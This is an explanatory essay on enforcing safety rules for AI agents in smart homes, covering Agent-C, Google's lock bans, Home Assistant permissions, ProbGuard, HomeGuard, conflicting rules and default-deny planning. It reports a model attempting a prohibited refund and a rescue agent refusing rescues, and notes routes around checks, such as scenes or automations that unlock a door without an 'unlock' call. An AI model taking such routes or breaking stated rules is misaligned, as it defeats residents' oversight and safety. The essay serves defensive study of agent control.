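A mask can only allow or forbid an action, while this check can also request a resident's approval. At 17:25 it would hold the agent's call and message the phone of a resident who is five minutes away. The same resident could approve letting a plumber in while at the office.

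Rules about the order of events need a record of earlier tool calls. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which stores each call, its result and the relevant state. Before a new call runs, a logic solver checks whether the record would still satisfy every rule with that call added. A home could use this to require that the agent verify a visitor's code before it unlocks the door. If the call fails the check, Agent-C makes the model write another. With open-weight models, Agent-C can intervene while the model is still writing, which resembles a mask on each word. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal all the probabilities this needs, so with those models Agent-C rejects larger pieces of output and samples again.

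Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on customer service for a shop and an airline. With Agent-C, rule compliance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5, and both models also completed more tasks. Open-weight models complied 38% of the time on average without a check, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 tried to send a refund to the wrong account although its instructions prohibited this. A household that only tells the model about the lock rule is relying on the model to follow instructions, though newer models may do this better.

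The perfect score covers only calls that the checking program can interpret. In a home, an agent could start a stored "welcome home" scene that unlocks the door, or write an automation that unlocks it every day at 17:25. Neither call is named "unlock", so the check has to look inside scenes and automations or sit directly in front of the lock, as Maverick does, where every unlock request arrives as the same command.

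### Google's unconditional ban

Google has a simpler rule for locks, which doesn't depend on who is home. As of January 2026, Google's *Blocked actions in automations on Android* lists commands that apps can't include in automations. These include unlocking doors, gates and garages, opening or closing windows, and turning on ovens, but not locking doors. The check happens when somebody writes the automation, not each time it runs.

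A similar ban applies to outside AI agents, which can't unlock doors through Google's Home MCP, according to *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents* (Constantin, 2026). Google announced the service on September 16, 2026 (Li, 2026, *Google Home MCP lets Antigravity, Claude control your smart home*). It uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to tools and data, to let agents such as Claude and OpenClaw control devices and read their history. An agent needs the user's explicit authorization to connect, according to Tom's Guide's *Google just made a huge smart home move*, and Google warns in its documentation that connecting one "can result in unexpected or even undesired behaviour". The service opened to US subscribers of a $20-a-month plan.

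Google has also restricted its own assistant. The Google Home extension in the Gemini app can't perform some actions on locks, doors and garage doors, according to Google's support page.

The unconditional ban's great advantage is that it needs no information about the home. Unlike the conditional rule, which a false occupancy reading can lift, it applies regardless of sensor readings. Google doesn't have to define "nobody home" or know anything about the agent, and a tester can check the ban with a single call.

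The ban prevents the agent from unlocking the door even when it should. In the example home, the conditional rule forbids "unlock" in eight states, and the ban forbids it in all 24. In eight of the 16 additional states, the ban makes no practical difference because the door is already unlocked. In the other eight, somebody is home and the door is locked, and there is smoke in four of those states.

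Because locking is still allowed, the ban also makes locking irreversible for the agent. If it locks the door while a resident is taking out the trash, it can't let her back in. If it extends the bolt while the door is open, it can't retract the bolt to let the door close.

The list for automations is stricter and blocks several corrective actions. It would block AutoTap's standard rule, "if it begins to rain, close the window", as well as closing the motorized front door or shutting a valve to stop a leak. Google may have reasons for this, since a motorized window can trap a hand. But the ban prevents automations from using these devices to restore an invariant that somebody else has broken. It also prevents them from turning on a heater or boiler, although changing a thermostat's target temperature isn't on the list.

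As of March 2026, Google's developer policies require device makers to ask for a second verification, such as a PIN or a confirmation on a secured phone, when someone uses an app or voice command for any operation that leaves a device less secure, such as unlocking a door. Makers of cloud-connected devices may let users turn this verification off after setting it up. A PIN protects against an agent only if the agent doesn't have it, so a resident who types it into a chat with the agent removes the safeguard.

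Under the same policies, developers may not use data from the platform to train AI models, and those who use Google's programming interfaces for the home may keep the data for at most ten days. A system like Jarvis, which learns from the residents' recorded behavior, would have trouble meeting either condition. Developers also need written approval for a program meant mainly to save energy, as most of the learning controllers described at the beginning are. They may not offer a program as an emergency service, so even without the ban, they might not be able to advertise that an agent unlocks the door in a fire.

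### Home Assistant's permissions

Home Assistant leaves more of the decision to the household. According to Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol*, its main connection gives an outside agent every available set of tools by default. One of these sets can read all the home's data and perform any action, so the connection requires an administrator account. The household can instead limit the agent to "Device control", which covers only the devices that the residents have exposed to their voice assistant. The main connection also has a read-only setting, but each set of tools has its own web address, where the setting has no effect. A household that wants a read-only agent therefore has to check which address the agent uses.

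Under "Device control", hiding the lock stops the agent from unlocking the door, but also from locking it or seeing whether it is locked. If the residents go to bed at 23:00 and forget to lock the door, an agent under Google's ban could still lock it, while this one couldn't detect that it was unlocked. Exposing the lock solves that problem but requires another check to prevent unlocking. According to Home Assistant's instructions, Claude asks for permission before it calls a tool, but a household that connects a different agent may not have that safeguard.

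Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez show why people accept broader access. They wanted agents that could recover from power failures, lost connections and conflicting sensor readings. The interface for exposed devices was too limited because it excludes administrative tasks, so they gave their agents a more powerful one. But an agent that can repair a broken automation can also change a working one, including the one that locks the door.

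### When checking the next action is too late

A robot can pass a check at every step and still end up about to break a rule. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that turns on the stove to cook dinner and then goes to the porch for a package. The robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on, so going to the porch breaks no rule until ten minutes have passed. The paper criticizes AgentSpec because its rules typically react only when a violation is imminent or has already happened.

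A shield solves this problem by planning for the worst case its model allows, whereas ProbGuard estimates what the agent will probably do. It records the agent at work, reduces each moment to a few yes-or-no facts, and counts how often one combination of facts follows another. In the stove example, the records contain 184 transitions that start with the robot in the kitchen and the stove off. The stove came on next in 31 of these, so the estimated probability is about 17%. ProbGuard uses all such estimates to calculate the probability that the robot will stay safe, and intervenes when this falls below a threshold.

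In household tasks, prompting the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behavior by 65%, and the agent still completed 80% of the tasks it would otherwise have finished. The strictest version, which halts the agent, reduced unsafe behavior by 94% but left more tasks unfinished. These reductions are useful, but an invariant allows no violations. Halting can also cause a violation, because a robot that stops on the porch leaves the stove on past the ten-minute limit. Wang and colleagues also mention a better response, which is to turn the stove off remotely.

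The estimates also describe a particular agent. If the household switches to another language model, or the manufacturer updates the current one, the old counts may no longer predict the agent's behavior, though a shield's worst-case model of the stove would still be valid.

### Judging risk from a picture

The lock and stove rules each depend on a few facts that somebody can list in advance. Many dangers a household robot faces can't be listed this way. "Heat the food in the microwave" is a harmless instruction if the bowl is ceramic but a dangerous one if it is metal. *HomeGuard* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that written rules can't cover such cases because the number of combinations of objects and actions grows too fast. Fifty objects form 1,225 pairs, and ten possible actions for each pair make 12,250 cases, even before considering whether anything is hot, wet or switched on.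 The rules would also need a reliable text description of every object in a cluttered kitchen.

HomeGuard replaces the written conditions with a vision-language model, which takes an image and an instruction and produces a judgment in text. The model checks whether the instruction itself is destructive, marks the object the robot is supposed to handle, marks anything nearby that could make the action dangerous, and then decides whether the action is safe. Lu and colleagues trained it on about 16,000 scenes made by editing photographs of real rooms. Many scenes came in pairs, for example with a metal bowl in one and a ceramic bowl in the other. During training, they rewarded the model for marking the right areas as well as for reaching the right verdict.

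*EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach but puts more emphasis on the proposed action. A power strip under a plant is dangerous if the robot waters the plant, but not if the robot moves the strip away. The training data consisted of 15,100 pairs of images and actions, including scenes with several hazards and scenes where the hazard is unrelated to the action.

These judges can recognize dangers that nobody has written a rule for. But unlike a shield, they have no proof behind them, so one can only measure how often they are wrong.

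### Missed hazards and false alarms

Lu and colleagues tested HomeGuard and its competitors on 512 dangerous scenes and 272 safe ones. The table shows how many hazards each system missed, calculated from its detection rate.

| Judge | Dangerous scenes missed | Safe scenes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| HomeGuard, larger version | 9.0% | 13.1% |
| HomeGuard, smaller version | 10.0% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.6% | 25.2% |
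| GPT-4o mini | 12.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, HomeGuard's starting point | 32.4% | 32.6% |
| AgentSpec, using Qwen3-VL-8B | 33.3% | 28.4% |

HomeGuard did best on both measures, but it missed one dangerous scene in eleven, and its explanation matched the danger in only 75% of dangerous scenes. On two other sets of test scenes, its larger version missed 19% and 22% of the hazards and flagged 31% and 25% of the safe scenes as dangerous.

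The comparison with AgentSpec isn't a fair test of written rules in general. Lu and colleagues ran AgentSpec on top of Qwen3-VL-8B, and its results are close to those of the model alone. They probably reflect how well the model reads a picture more than how well a rule works once the facts are known. A rule about a lock that reports its own position wouldn't depend on image recognition.

False alarms matter because most commands are harmless. If a robot carried out 40 commands a day and one a month was dangerous, HomeGuard's error rates would produce about five false alarms a day, and only about one alarm in 170 would be real. Residents would soon learn to press "continue". The false-alarm rate is probably lower in practice, since the test's safe scenes were designed to resemble dangerous ones, but it would have to be far lower for people to pay attention to every warning.

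A model with a high detection rate can still be poor at telling dangerous scenes from safe ones. When Lu and colleagues trained the smaller HomeGuard without rewarding it for marking the right areas, it caught 91% of the dangers, slightly more than before, but it also flagged 42% of the safe scenes. Choi and colleagues found the same tendency in general-purpose models. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly classified 83.3% of harmless scenes as risky. When it monitored an agent's steps in a simulated home, it caught 88% of the dangerous ones, but only 22% of its alarms were correct.

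EMBGuard raised fewer false alarms, but its overall accuracy on real photographs was low. The larger version correctly classified 71% of synthetic test scenes and 54% of 329 real ones. The best model in the comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 58% on the real scenes. On a balanced sample of the real scenes, four people averaged 85.6%, GPT-5.1 scored 55.5%, and both versions of EMBGuard scored 50.5%. If half of those scenes were dangerous, random guessing would have scored about 50%. All of these models date from 2025 or are built on models from that year, so newer ones may have narrowed the gap with people.

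An accurate explanation of the danger also helps a model choose the right precaution. When Choi and colleagues gave planning models the correct type of risk and the correct hazard, the models chose a suitable precaution 90% of the time, compared with 28% when both were wrong. For example, a robot that mistakes an electrical hazard for a slippery floor may dry the floor but still switch on the kettle.

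A picture also leaves out some of the facts needed to apply a rule. Choi and colleagues mention a lit stove outside the camera's view. Similarly, a photograph of the front door doesn't show whether anybody is upstairs. HomeGuard judges single images, so it can't measure how long a door has been unlocked. In the researchers' tests, it also took about ten seconds per judgment, a third of the time allowed by the 30-second rule, while EMBGuard takes under a second.

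A household robot could use both methods. Written rules would cover the lock, the stove and other devices that report their own state, and a learned judge would look for metal bowls and wet power strips. The judge should be able to stop an action that the rules allow, but not override a rule that forbids one. The guarantee for the lock would then hold even when the judge is wrong, although the judge's false alarms could delay a useful command.

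### From a sentence to a check

Residents state their rules in ordinary language, which a person or program must translate into conditions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020) trained one neural network to convert a sentence into a representation of forbidden states, and another to choose actions based on it. The agent broke fewer rules than earlier methods, but the rule existed only as numbers inside a network, so residents could not read or correct it.

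A language model can now take the sentence without translation, but the evidence that this works is weak, at least for judging pictures. Lu and colleagues added written safety principles to the instructions of the model behind the smaller HomeGuard, without further training. The model then detected 71% of the dangers, up from 67%, but it also flagged 36% of the safe scenes, up from 29%.

Alternatively, a language model can write the formal rule once, and an ordinary program then enforces it. This confines the model's mistakes to a short text that people can inspect before it takes effect. Kamath and colleagues report that leading models can translate ordinary language into Agent-C's rules.

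But people can overlook mistakes in such a text. One of the shop's policies allows a refund only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. Kamath and colleagues translate this as a condition that the payment method must match the original one or contain the text "gift_card", and they call the translation faithful. But the condition doesn't check whether the card exists or whose it is. Unless another part of the system checks this, a refund could go to somebody else's gift card while Agent-C reports full compliance.

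The sentence "Don't unlock the door when we're out" leaves just as much for the translator to decide:

| Words | What the translator has to decide | What a wrong choice could cause |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't" | Whether the rule covers only the agent or residents too | A resident with a key sets off an alarm |
| "unlock" | Whether scenes and automations count | The "welcome home" scene unlocks an empty house |
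| "the door" | Which doors are meant | The agent unlocks the back door |
| "when we're out" | Which sensor to use, and how old its reading may be | A dead battery suspends the rule all day |

Time limits cause similar trouble. The stove rule forbids the robot to leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes. A simple translation starts a timer when the robot leaves and resets it when the robot returns, so a robot that briefly returns every nine minutes complies even if a pot boils dry. The translator has to decide whether a return counts only if the robot also checks the stove.

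For a small home, a program could find many of these ambiguities by comparing possible translations. Suppose the model proposes both "the agent never unlocks an empty house" and "the agent never unlocks an empty house, and locks it if somebody else leaves it unlocked". Because there are only 24 states and four actions, the program can list every case in which the two differ. It would find that they differ at 08:11, when the house is empty and unlocked, and could ask, "If you leave without locking the door, should I lock it?" A resident can answer that without learning a rule language. McCall and colleagues found that most people could fix a faulty lock rule once somebody pointed it out, which suggests that such questions would work better than asking residents to write the rule themselves. But the program can find only differences between the translations it has, so it would not ask about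 the back door if every translation omitted it.

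## Incomplete rules, conflicting rules and differing homes

If a safety policy doesn't mention the back door, an agent can leave it unlocked all day and still obey every rule. A better mask, shield or sensor wouldn't change that. The same goes for any other danger that nobody has written down, which suggests a general argument:

1. Enforcement guarantees only the rules that somebody has written.
2. Whether an action is dangerous depends on the circumstances.
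3. Homes differ in their devices, layout and residents.
4. Therefore, no fixed list of rules covers every hazard in every home.

### How far the argument goes

Almost by definition, a shield guarantees protection only against the dangers its written rules cover. A shield designed to interfere as little as possible even has to leave other dangers alone, because it may block only actions that could break a written rule. A rule may happen to prevent other harms, but no proof covers them. One way around this is to make the rule "do nothing that isn't on this list". That covers dangers nobody has thought of if they come from something the agent does, but not if they come from doing nothing, such as leaving a valve open during a leak.

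Whether a heating action is safe depends on circumstances. The 30 device rules that Celik and colleagues published with IoTGuard include one against running a heater while the user is away, unless it has to be on before a time the user has set. The same paper describes turning off the heat in winter as dangerous, presumably because pipes can freeze. Rules can contain conditions, so a list can cover such circumstances and still be complete. With 24 states and four actions, somebody could judge all 96 state-action pairs in an afternoon. Adding a sprinkler, a leak sensor and a water valve would give the example home 192 states, and two valve commands would bring the number of pairs to 1,152, which would be tedious but possible to judge. The main difficulty is that safety can depend on facts missing from the state, such as whether the pipes run through an unheated attic.

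Homes differ. Bertino and Nadjm-Tehrani say that designers have to identify safety policies for each environment, and Mazhar and colleagues say that nobody can assume prior knowledge of what users will require. How much this matters depends on what the agent can do. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks that test the safety or security of AI agents. Only five stated general rules that could be checked against the agent's actions, and all five were for agents with a narrow job, such as changing airline tickets. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had such rules. A nearly complete list of rules is plausible for an agent that controls a lock and a heater, because its job is also narrow, but not for one that can write automations for every device in the house.

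A short list could still be useful, because the conclusion is about the number of hazards, not the amount of harm. Suppose a home has 1,000 hazards, and the harm each does is inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth worst does a tenth as much harm as the worst. The ten worst then account for 39% of all harm. If harm is inversely proportional to the square of the rank instead, they account for 94%. We would need data to know which is closer to the truth for real homes, but fire, gas, flooding and intruders probably rank near the top almost everywhere.

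A list can also be wrong about the hazards it does cover. Under one of Celik and colleagues' rules, the door must not be unlocked when a camera "does not recognize an unauthorized face". Taken literally, this rule allows the door to unlock only when the camera recognizes someone who is not allowed in. Another rule forbids running the sprinkler system when soil moisture is below a threshold, which is when a garden needs water. The researchers presumably meant "authorized" and "above", but a program would enforce the rules as written.

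### Two rules that cannot both hold

The same list contains a conflict between two sensible rules. One requires the door to be locked when the user is away or asleep. The other requires it to be unlocked when there is smoke. Leaving sleep aside for the moment, the pair is

G (away → locked)

G (smoke → ¬locked)

In an empty house with smoke, the door would have to be both locked and unlocked. Together the rules therefore imply

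G ¬(away ∧ smoke)

which says that there is never smoke in an empty house. The agent has no command that could guarantee this.

The two rules together exclude ten of the 24 states, including all four with smoke and nobody home. No shield can enforce both, even if the bolt moves instantly and nobody turns it by hand. The safe set is empty because residents can always wake up and go out, and a fire can then start in the empty house.

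More generous deadlines can let an agent obey both rules without helping anybody. Suppose the door may never be unlocked for more than 30 seconds while nobody is home, and never locked for more than 30 seconds while there is smoke. If the door is closed and the bolt is reliable, the agent can comply by switching the bolt between locked and unlocked every 20 seconds until the fire is out.

Maverick, the mediator that Mazhar and colleagues built, would probably do something similar with the original pair. When the lock reported "unlocked", the first rule's corrective action would lock it, and when it reported "locked", the second rule's would unlock it. Maverick's checking tool might not warn the household. It tests whether at least one state satisfies all the rules, and here 14 do. The pair would also pass its check of corrective actions, because the smoke might clear.

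A stricter test would catch the conflict before the household installs the rules. The door can be open or closed, smoke can be present or absent, and the residents can be awake, asleep or away, which makes 12 combinations that the agent doesn't control. For each one, a program can check whether either position of the lock satisfies every rule. Neither position satisfies both rules in two of the combinations, or in four if the lock rule also covers sleeping residents.

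### An exception, a ranking or a count

The simplest repair is to write an exception into the lock rule:

G ((away ∧ ¬smoke) → locked)

Each of the 12 combinations now has a permitted lock position. But smoke, or anything the detector mistakes for smoke, now unlocks the house even when it is empty. If the residents are out for nine hours a day, five days a week, about 27% of false alarms at random times would unlock an empty house. Exceptions also become hard to manage as the policy grows, because 30 rules form 435 pairs that could conflict.

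Ranking the rules avoids rewriting them. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that filters a trained agent's possible actions. Given the current state and those actions, the supervisor determines which obligations and prohibitions apply and masks the actions that would violate them.

The supervisor uses defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligations in which a rule normally applies but another can override it. A rule creates an obligation if its conditions hold and every applicable rule for the opposite ranks lower. If the smoke rule ranks above the lock rule, smoke in an empty house creates only the obligation to unlock. In the example home, this gives the same behavior as the exception. But with ranking, the designer can also add a carbon monoxide rule above the lock rule without changing the lock rule's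 text.

The logic also has rules under which one thing counts as another. Neufeld and colleagues' test used a version of Pac-Man in which eating ghosts is forbidden. Moving north counts as eating a ghost if a vulnerable ghost is within reach in that direction. In a home, starting the "welcome home" scene could count as unlocking the front door, so every rule about unlocking would also apply to starting the scene.

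A ranking can produce bad results if it leaves something out. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) describes a simulated rescue agent that ranks states by how well they avoid hazards. Before each step, it checks whether another action would lead to a better-ranked state. If so, it takes that action instead, even when that means refusing to rescue victims from dangerous areas.

If no action obeys every rule, Neufeld and colleagues' supervisor chooses the lesser evil by a count:

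score = rules obeyed − rules violated

The table applies this to an empty house with smoke, assuming that nobody has ranked the rules.

| Safety policy | Score for locking | Score for unlocking |
|---|---|---|
| "Locked when nobody is home" and "unlocked when there is smoke" | 0 | 0 |
| The same, plus "never unlock an empty house" | 1 | −1 |
| The first two, plus "never lock a door during a fire" | −1 | 1 |

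The original pair of rules produces a tie. If the agent's learned values break the tie, the door unlocks because that might save a resident from waiting, a reason unrelated to the fire. Adding a rule that largely repeats another changes the outcome, so the decision depends on how many rules someone wrote for the same concern.

Weights would help with this. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, train agents to minimize penalties for violations. Their method can also handle exceptions and duties that arise only after a violation, such as a duty to call a resident if the agent has had to unlock an empty house. But somebody has to choose the penalties, and these bring the same difficulties as any other penalty for violations. For two rules about one lock, an exception is easier to read and test than any of these methods.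 Ranking the rules becomes worthwhile in a longer policy, and counting violations is a last resort for conflicts nobody foresaw.

### What "locked" should mean

Building codes suggest that much of this conflict comes from the word "locked". The International Residential Code, as quoted on The Building Code Forum, requires every dwelling to have at least one exit door that people can readily open from inside "without the use of a key or special knowledge or effort". The International Building Code has the same requirement for exit doors in general. iDigHardware's *2021 International Building Code* (2021) adds that a single motion must release all latches and locks, with some exceptions. Official commentary, also quoted on The Building Code Forum, says an exit door may be locked against people coming in as long as people inside can open it.

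"Locked" should therefore mean locked from outside. If the inside handle always draws back the bolt mechanically, the household can have two rules that never conflict:

G (away → locked from outside)

G (openable from inside)

The second rule needs no sensor or mask, because the agent has no command that affects the handle. It also makes mistakes about occupancy less dangerous. A motion sensor may fail to detect somebody asleep on the sofa and report an empty house, but that person can still walk out. In the example home, the residents asleep at 02:10 can escape through a door that remains locked to strangers.

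Unlocking the door when there is smoke can still help rescuers get in. The household can weigh that against false alarms, knowing that nobody's escape depends on whether the door unlocks.

These are American model codes, and what applies depends on local law. The City of Chicago and Henderson County's *Means of Egress* use very similar wording. Doors & Hardware (2014) lists exceptions for prisons and for night latches and security devices on homes, so an existing front door may not open as easily as the general rule suggests. The City of Salina warns in a handout that bars over a bedroom window can make it useless as an escape route unless they release from inside without a key.

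### The leak detector and the sprinklers

A rule for fires and a rule for floods can conflict over water, and rewording them does not remove the conflict. Mazhar and colleagues describe a home with two apps. One turns on the sprinklers when there is smoke and the temperature passes a threshold. The other closes the main water valve when a sensor detects flooding. Both apps work as designed, but during a fire, water from the sprinklers collects on the floor, the leak sensor reports a flood, and the second app shuts off the water while the fire is still burning.

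Celik and colleagues' IoTGuard has the user decide in advance which action to block. If the user hasn't, it either applies the first matching rule or asks at the time. Asking doesn't work at 02:10 because someone has to be awake to answer. Applying the first match gives the right result when the fire comes before the flood. But if "first" refers to time, a pipe that has been dripping since noon would keep the valve closed when a fire starts in the evening.

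Maverick uses the invariant "if the sprinkler is on, then the water valve is open". While the sprinklers are running, it drops any command to close the valve, and it opens the valve if it is already closed. In a simulated home, Mazhar and colleagues closed the valve before the sprinklers came on, and Maverick reopened it. This puts fire protection ahead of preventing water damage, which seems right in nearly every home.

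However, the rule applies whenever the sprinkler is on, even if there is no fire. If a faulty sprinkler comes on in an empty house, Maverick will hold the valve open while the rooms flood. Adding "and there is smoke" to the condition would prevent that, but a smoke detector destroyed by the fire may stop reporting smoke, so the system would have to treat a silent detector as a possible fire.

### One rule in four other homes

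Closing the valve at the first sign of a leak creates no such conflict in a house without sprinklers, but the same rule becomes dangerous in a house that has them. The rule "The front door is locked when nobody is home" also needs changes when it is used in a different home.

A house made from two joined apartments may have two front doors. A program that looks for a device called "front door" may find only one. If it finds both, it has to require both to be locked, since a rule that accepts either one would allow the other to stay unlocked. The second door and its lock also increase the number of states from 24 to 96, and an agent that sends one command a minute needs two minutes to lock both doors.

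In an apartment building, the front door may open into a shared hallway. "Nobody home" could then refer to one apartment or to the whole building, and a motion sensor in the hallway can't distinguish a resident from a neighbor. If one household's agent unlocks the street door because of smoke from a toaster, it unlocks the building for everybody. The agents of four households could also send that door four different commands.

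When a resident with dementia is home alone, the lock rule doesn't apply because somebody is in the house. The front door may therefore stay unlocked for hours, and she might let a stranger in or wander off. If the family locked it from both sides, she would be trapped in a fire, which the exit-door requirement is meant to prevent. A better pair of rules would keep the door locked to anyone outside whenever she is alone, and alert a relative when it opens.

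Some locks accept commands but don't report the position of the bolt. The home system then has only a record of the last command, which is out of date as soon as somebody turns the lock by hand. The agent can still send "lock" whenever the last person leaves, but neither the agent nor a monitor can check that the door is actually locked. The household has to either accept a rule that only requires the agent to send the command or buy a sensor that detects the bolt's position.

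A program that transfers rules between homes, as Bertino and Nadjm-Tehrani propose, would have to detect all these differences. A list of devices would reveal the second door and perhaps the missing bolt sensor, but not the neighbors or the diagnosis.

### Forbidding everything that is not allowed

If nobody can list all the dangers, the designer can list what is allowed and forbid the rest. Security engineers call this default-deny. Jarvis works this way, so it has no permission to unlock the door in a fire if there was no fire while it was learning.

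Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) formalize default-deny in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*. They describe the home by its features, such as the position of each door or the cleanliness of each carpet. The user has said that the agent may change some of these features and must not change others. The agent does not know whether it may change the rest, so it treats them as off-limits.

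Finding the best policy under this restriction is a linear program. Its variables x(s, a) are the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later times counting for less. The program maximizes

Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to two conditions. The visits to each state must match the start of the run and the transitions into that state:

Σ x(s′, a′) = γ Σ x(s, a) T(s′ | s, a) + (1 if s′ is the starting state, otherwise 0)

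And the agent must never visit a state in which a forbidden or unknown feature differs from its starting value:

x(s, a) = 0 for every such state s and every action a

In one example, a robot has to reach a switch. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet, two others require moving boxes that may contain something fragile, and a fourth requires opening a door. If the user has mentioned none of these things, all four routes are forbidden. The robot may have to take a long detour, or there may be no permitted route.

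The method protects whatever state the home starts in. If the agent in the example home takes over at 08:11, when the house is empty and unlocked, and nobody has told it about the lock, it has to leave the door unlocked. If a resident might turn the lock by hand, no policy satisfies the last condition, because the condition doesn't distinguish the agent's changes from other people's. Default-deny therefore works best for preventing side effects, such as a cleaning robot letting the cat out, and is a poor substitute for rules that require the agent to act.

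### Asking the residents

The agent can recover some of the lost usefulness by asking the user what it may change. Asking about every unknown feature would be unbearably tedious for the user, so Zhang, Durfee and Singh's agent first finds the features worth asking about. It plans as if it were allowed to change every unknown feature, and lists the ones the best plan would change. Then it plans again with various combinations of those features forbidden, and adds any new features that the resulting plans would change. In the example with the switch, the final list contains the carpet, two boxes and a door. It leaves out a third box and another door because no answer about them would affect the best plan.

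The agent may then ask one question about a limited number of features. It chooses the question with the smallest maximum regret, which is the most it could lose by not having asked a different question. Suppose a cleaning robot can reach the kitchen in two minutes across a new carpet, in four minutes through a door that keeps the cat in, or in ten minutes by a route that is certainly allowed. It may ask about only one feature:

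| Question | Worst case | Time needed | Time needed after the other question | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May I cross the carpet? | The carpet is forbidden and the door is allowed | 10 minutes | 4 minutes | 6 minutes |
| May I open the door? | The carpet is allowed and the door is forbidden | 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 8 minutes |

The robot asks about the carpet.

Zhang, Durfee and Singh tested the method in 1,500 simulated rooms, each a 6 × 6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets and at least one route that avoided them all. The method found a question with the smallest maximum regret in every case, and was much faster than an exhaustive search when the question could cover several carpets. A simpler method that adds promising features one at a time did almost as well for short questions. It fell furthest behind when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten mattered. Their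 later paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), deals with homes where no permitted plan exists at the start. The agent tries to ask about as few side effects as possible until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

These results concern which questions the agent asks. No residents took part in the grid experiment, so it doesn't show whether people would answer correctly. Many of their answers would also depend on circumstances. Zhang, Durfee and Singh give the example of an interior door that may stay open as long as the exterior doors are closed. Allowing for such conditions can greatly increase the number of cases the agent has to plan for.

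The agent also needs a model of how its actions affect every feature. If the model doesn't include the cat, the agent can't ask whether the cat may go out. The household therefore still needs a complete list of the things that matter, even though it no longer needs a complete list of rules.

### Searching for hazards systematically

Engineers have methods for finding hazards before an accident does. One is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which examines each command a controller can send. It considers what happens if the command is missing when needed, arrives when it does harm, or comes too early or too late. For commands that continue over time, it also considers stopping too soon and going on too long. Applied to the example home, it quickly produces a list like this:

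| Command | Missing when needed | Sent when harmful | Sent too early or too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | The house stands empty and unlocked | A resident taking out the trash is shut out | The bolt extends before the door has closed |
| Unlock | Rescuers lose time at the door | A stranger walks in | The door is open long before anybody arrives |
| Heat | The pipes freeze | A cloth on the heater catches fire | The house is cold at 17:30 |

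A list of forbidden actions would cover nothing in the first column, and the last column needs rules about time. The cloth on the heater also shows that the analysis can turn up facts that the home has no sensor to detect.

STPA can produce too many requirements to review easily. Hong and colleagues applied an automated version, based on the language model GPT-5, to an assistant that handles medical records with eight tools, and it produced 5,138 candidate requirements. At one minute each, reading them would take almost 86 hours. They sampled 205, merged similar ones into 77, sampled again, and ended up with 38 separate requirements. This was reasonable for a study of how rules can be enforced, but in a real home, a requirement that matters might be among the thousands left out.

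A manufacturer could do most of this work once for each kind of lock or valve. The household would then only have to consider what the manufacturer can't know, such as who lives there and where the pipes run.

Records of actual behavior can reveal further gaps in the rules. Neufeld and colleagues' supervisor logs what happens in each game. In a version of Pac-Man where the player may eat only one kind of ghost, the agent complied fully after the researchers added rules they had identified from the log. Finding a missing rule this way does little harm in a game, but in a home the log may not reveal the gap until it has caused a fire.

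### How much of a written policy a program can enforce

Even a written rule may be too vague for a program to enforce. Hong and colleagues measured how often this happens in the policies for three language-model agents, one that handles airline tickets, one that helps drivers by voice, and one that manages medical records. After removing sentences that weren't requirements for the agent's behavior, they judged that ordinary program code could enforce 93 of the remaining 126, or 74%.

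| Agent | Requirements | Enforceable by a program | Tasks with a violation, without checks | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline tickets | 51 | 42 (82%) | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant | 18 | 17 (94%) | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 (60%) | 23% | 59% | 67% |

Simple measures, such as checking a command's arguments or asking the user to confirm, were enough for 95% of the enforceable requirements. Only five needed rules about the order of events or a way to track where information goes. The lock rule would belong to the simple group, since a program only has to check whether anybody is home.

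The other 33 requirements fell into four main types: rules about the agent's tone, bans on making things up, prescribed procedures, and rules that relied on common sense. A household's "don't let strangers in" would be of the last type. Hong and colleagues point out that a designer can often replace such a rule with a cruder one that a program can check. The household's rule could become "unlock only for people on this list", which would keep out a few welcome visitors.

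The last three columns show results with GPT-5, a model from 2025. With the checks, the agents couldn't violate any requirement that the checks covered. They also completed at least as many tasks as before, although the small gain for airline tickets could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is because a blocked agent receives an explanation and can try something else. Precise bans may therefore reduce usefulness much less than a general ban on everything unfamiliar.

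None of the three policies was for a home, and language models wrote the medical one. The in-car assistant is the closest comparison because it also operates physical devices for the people around it, but its 94% comes from only 18 requirements. Each percentage is a share of the requirements already written down, so a policy with no rule about the back door could still score 100%.
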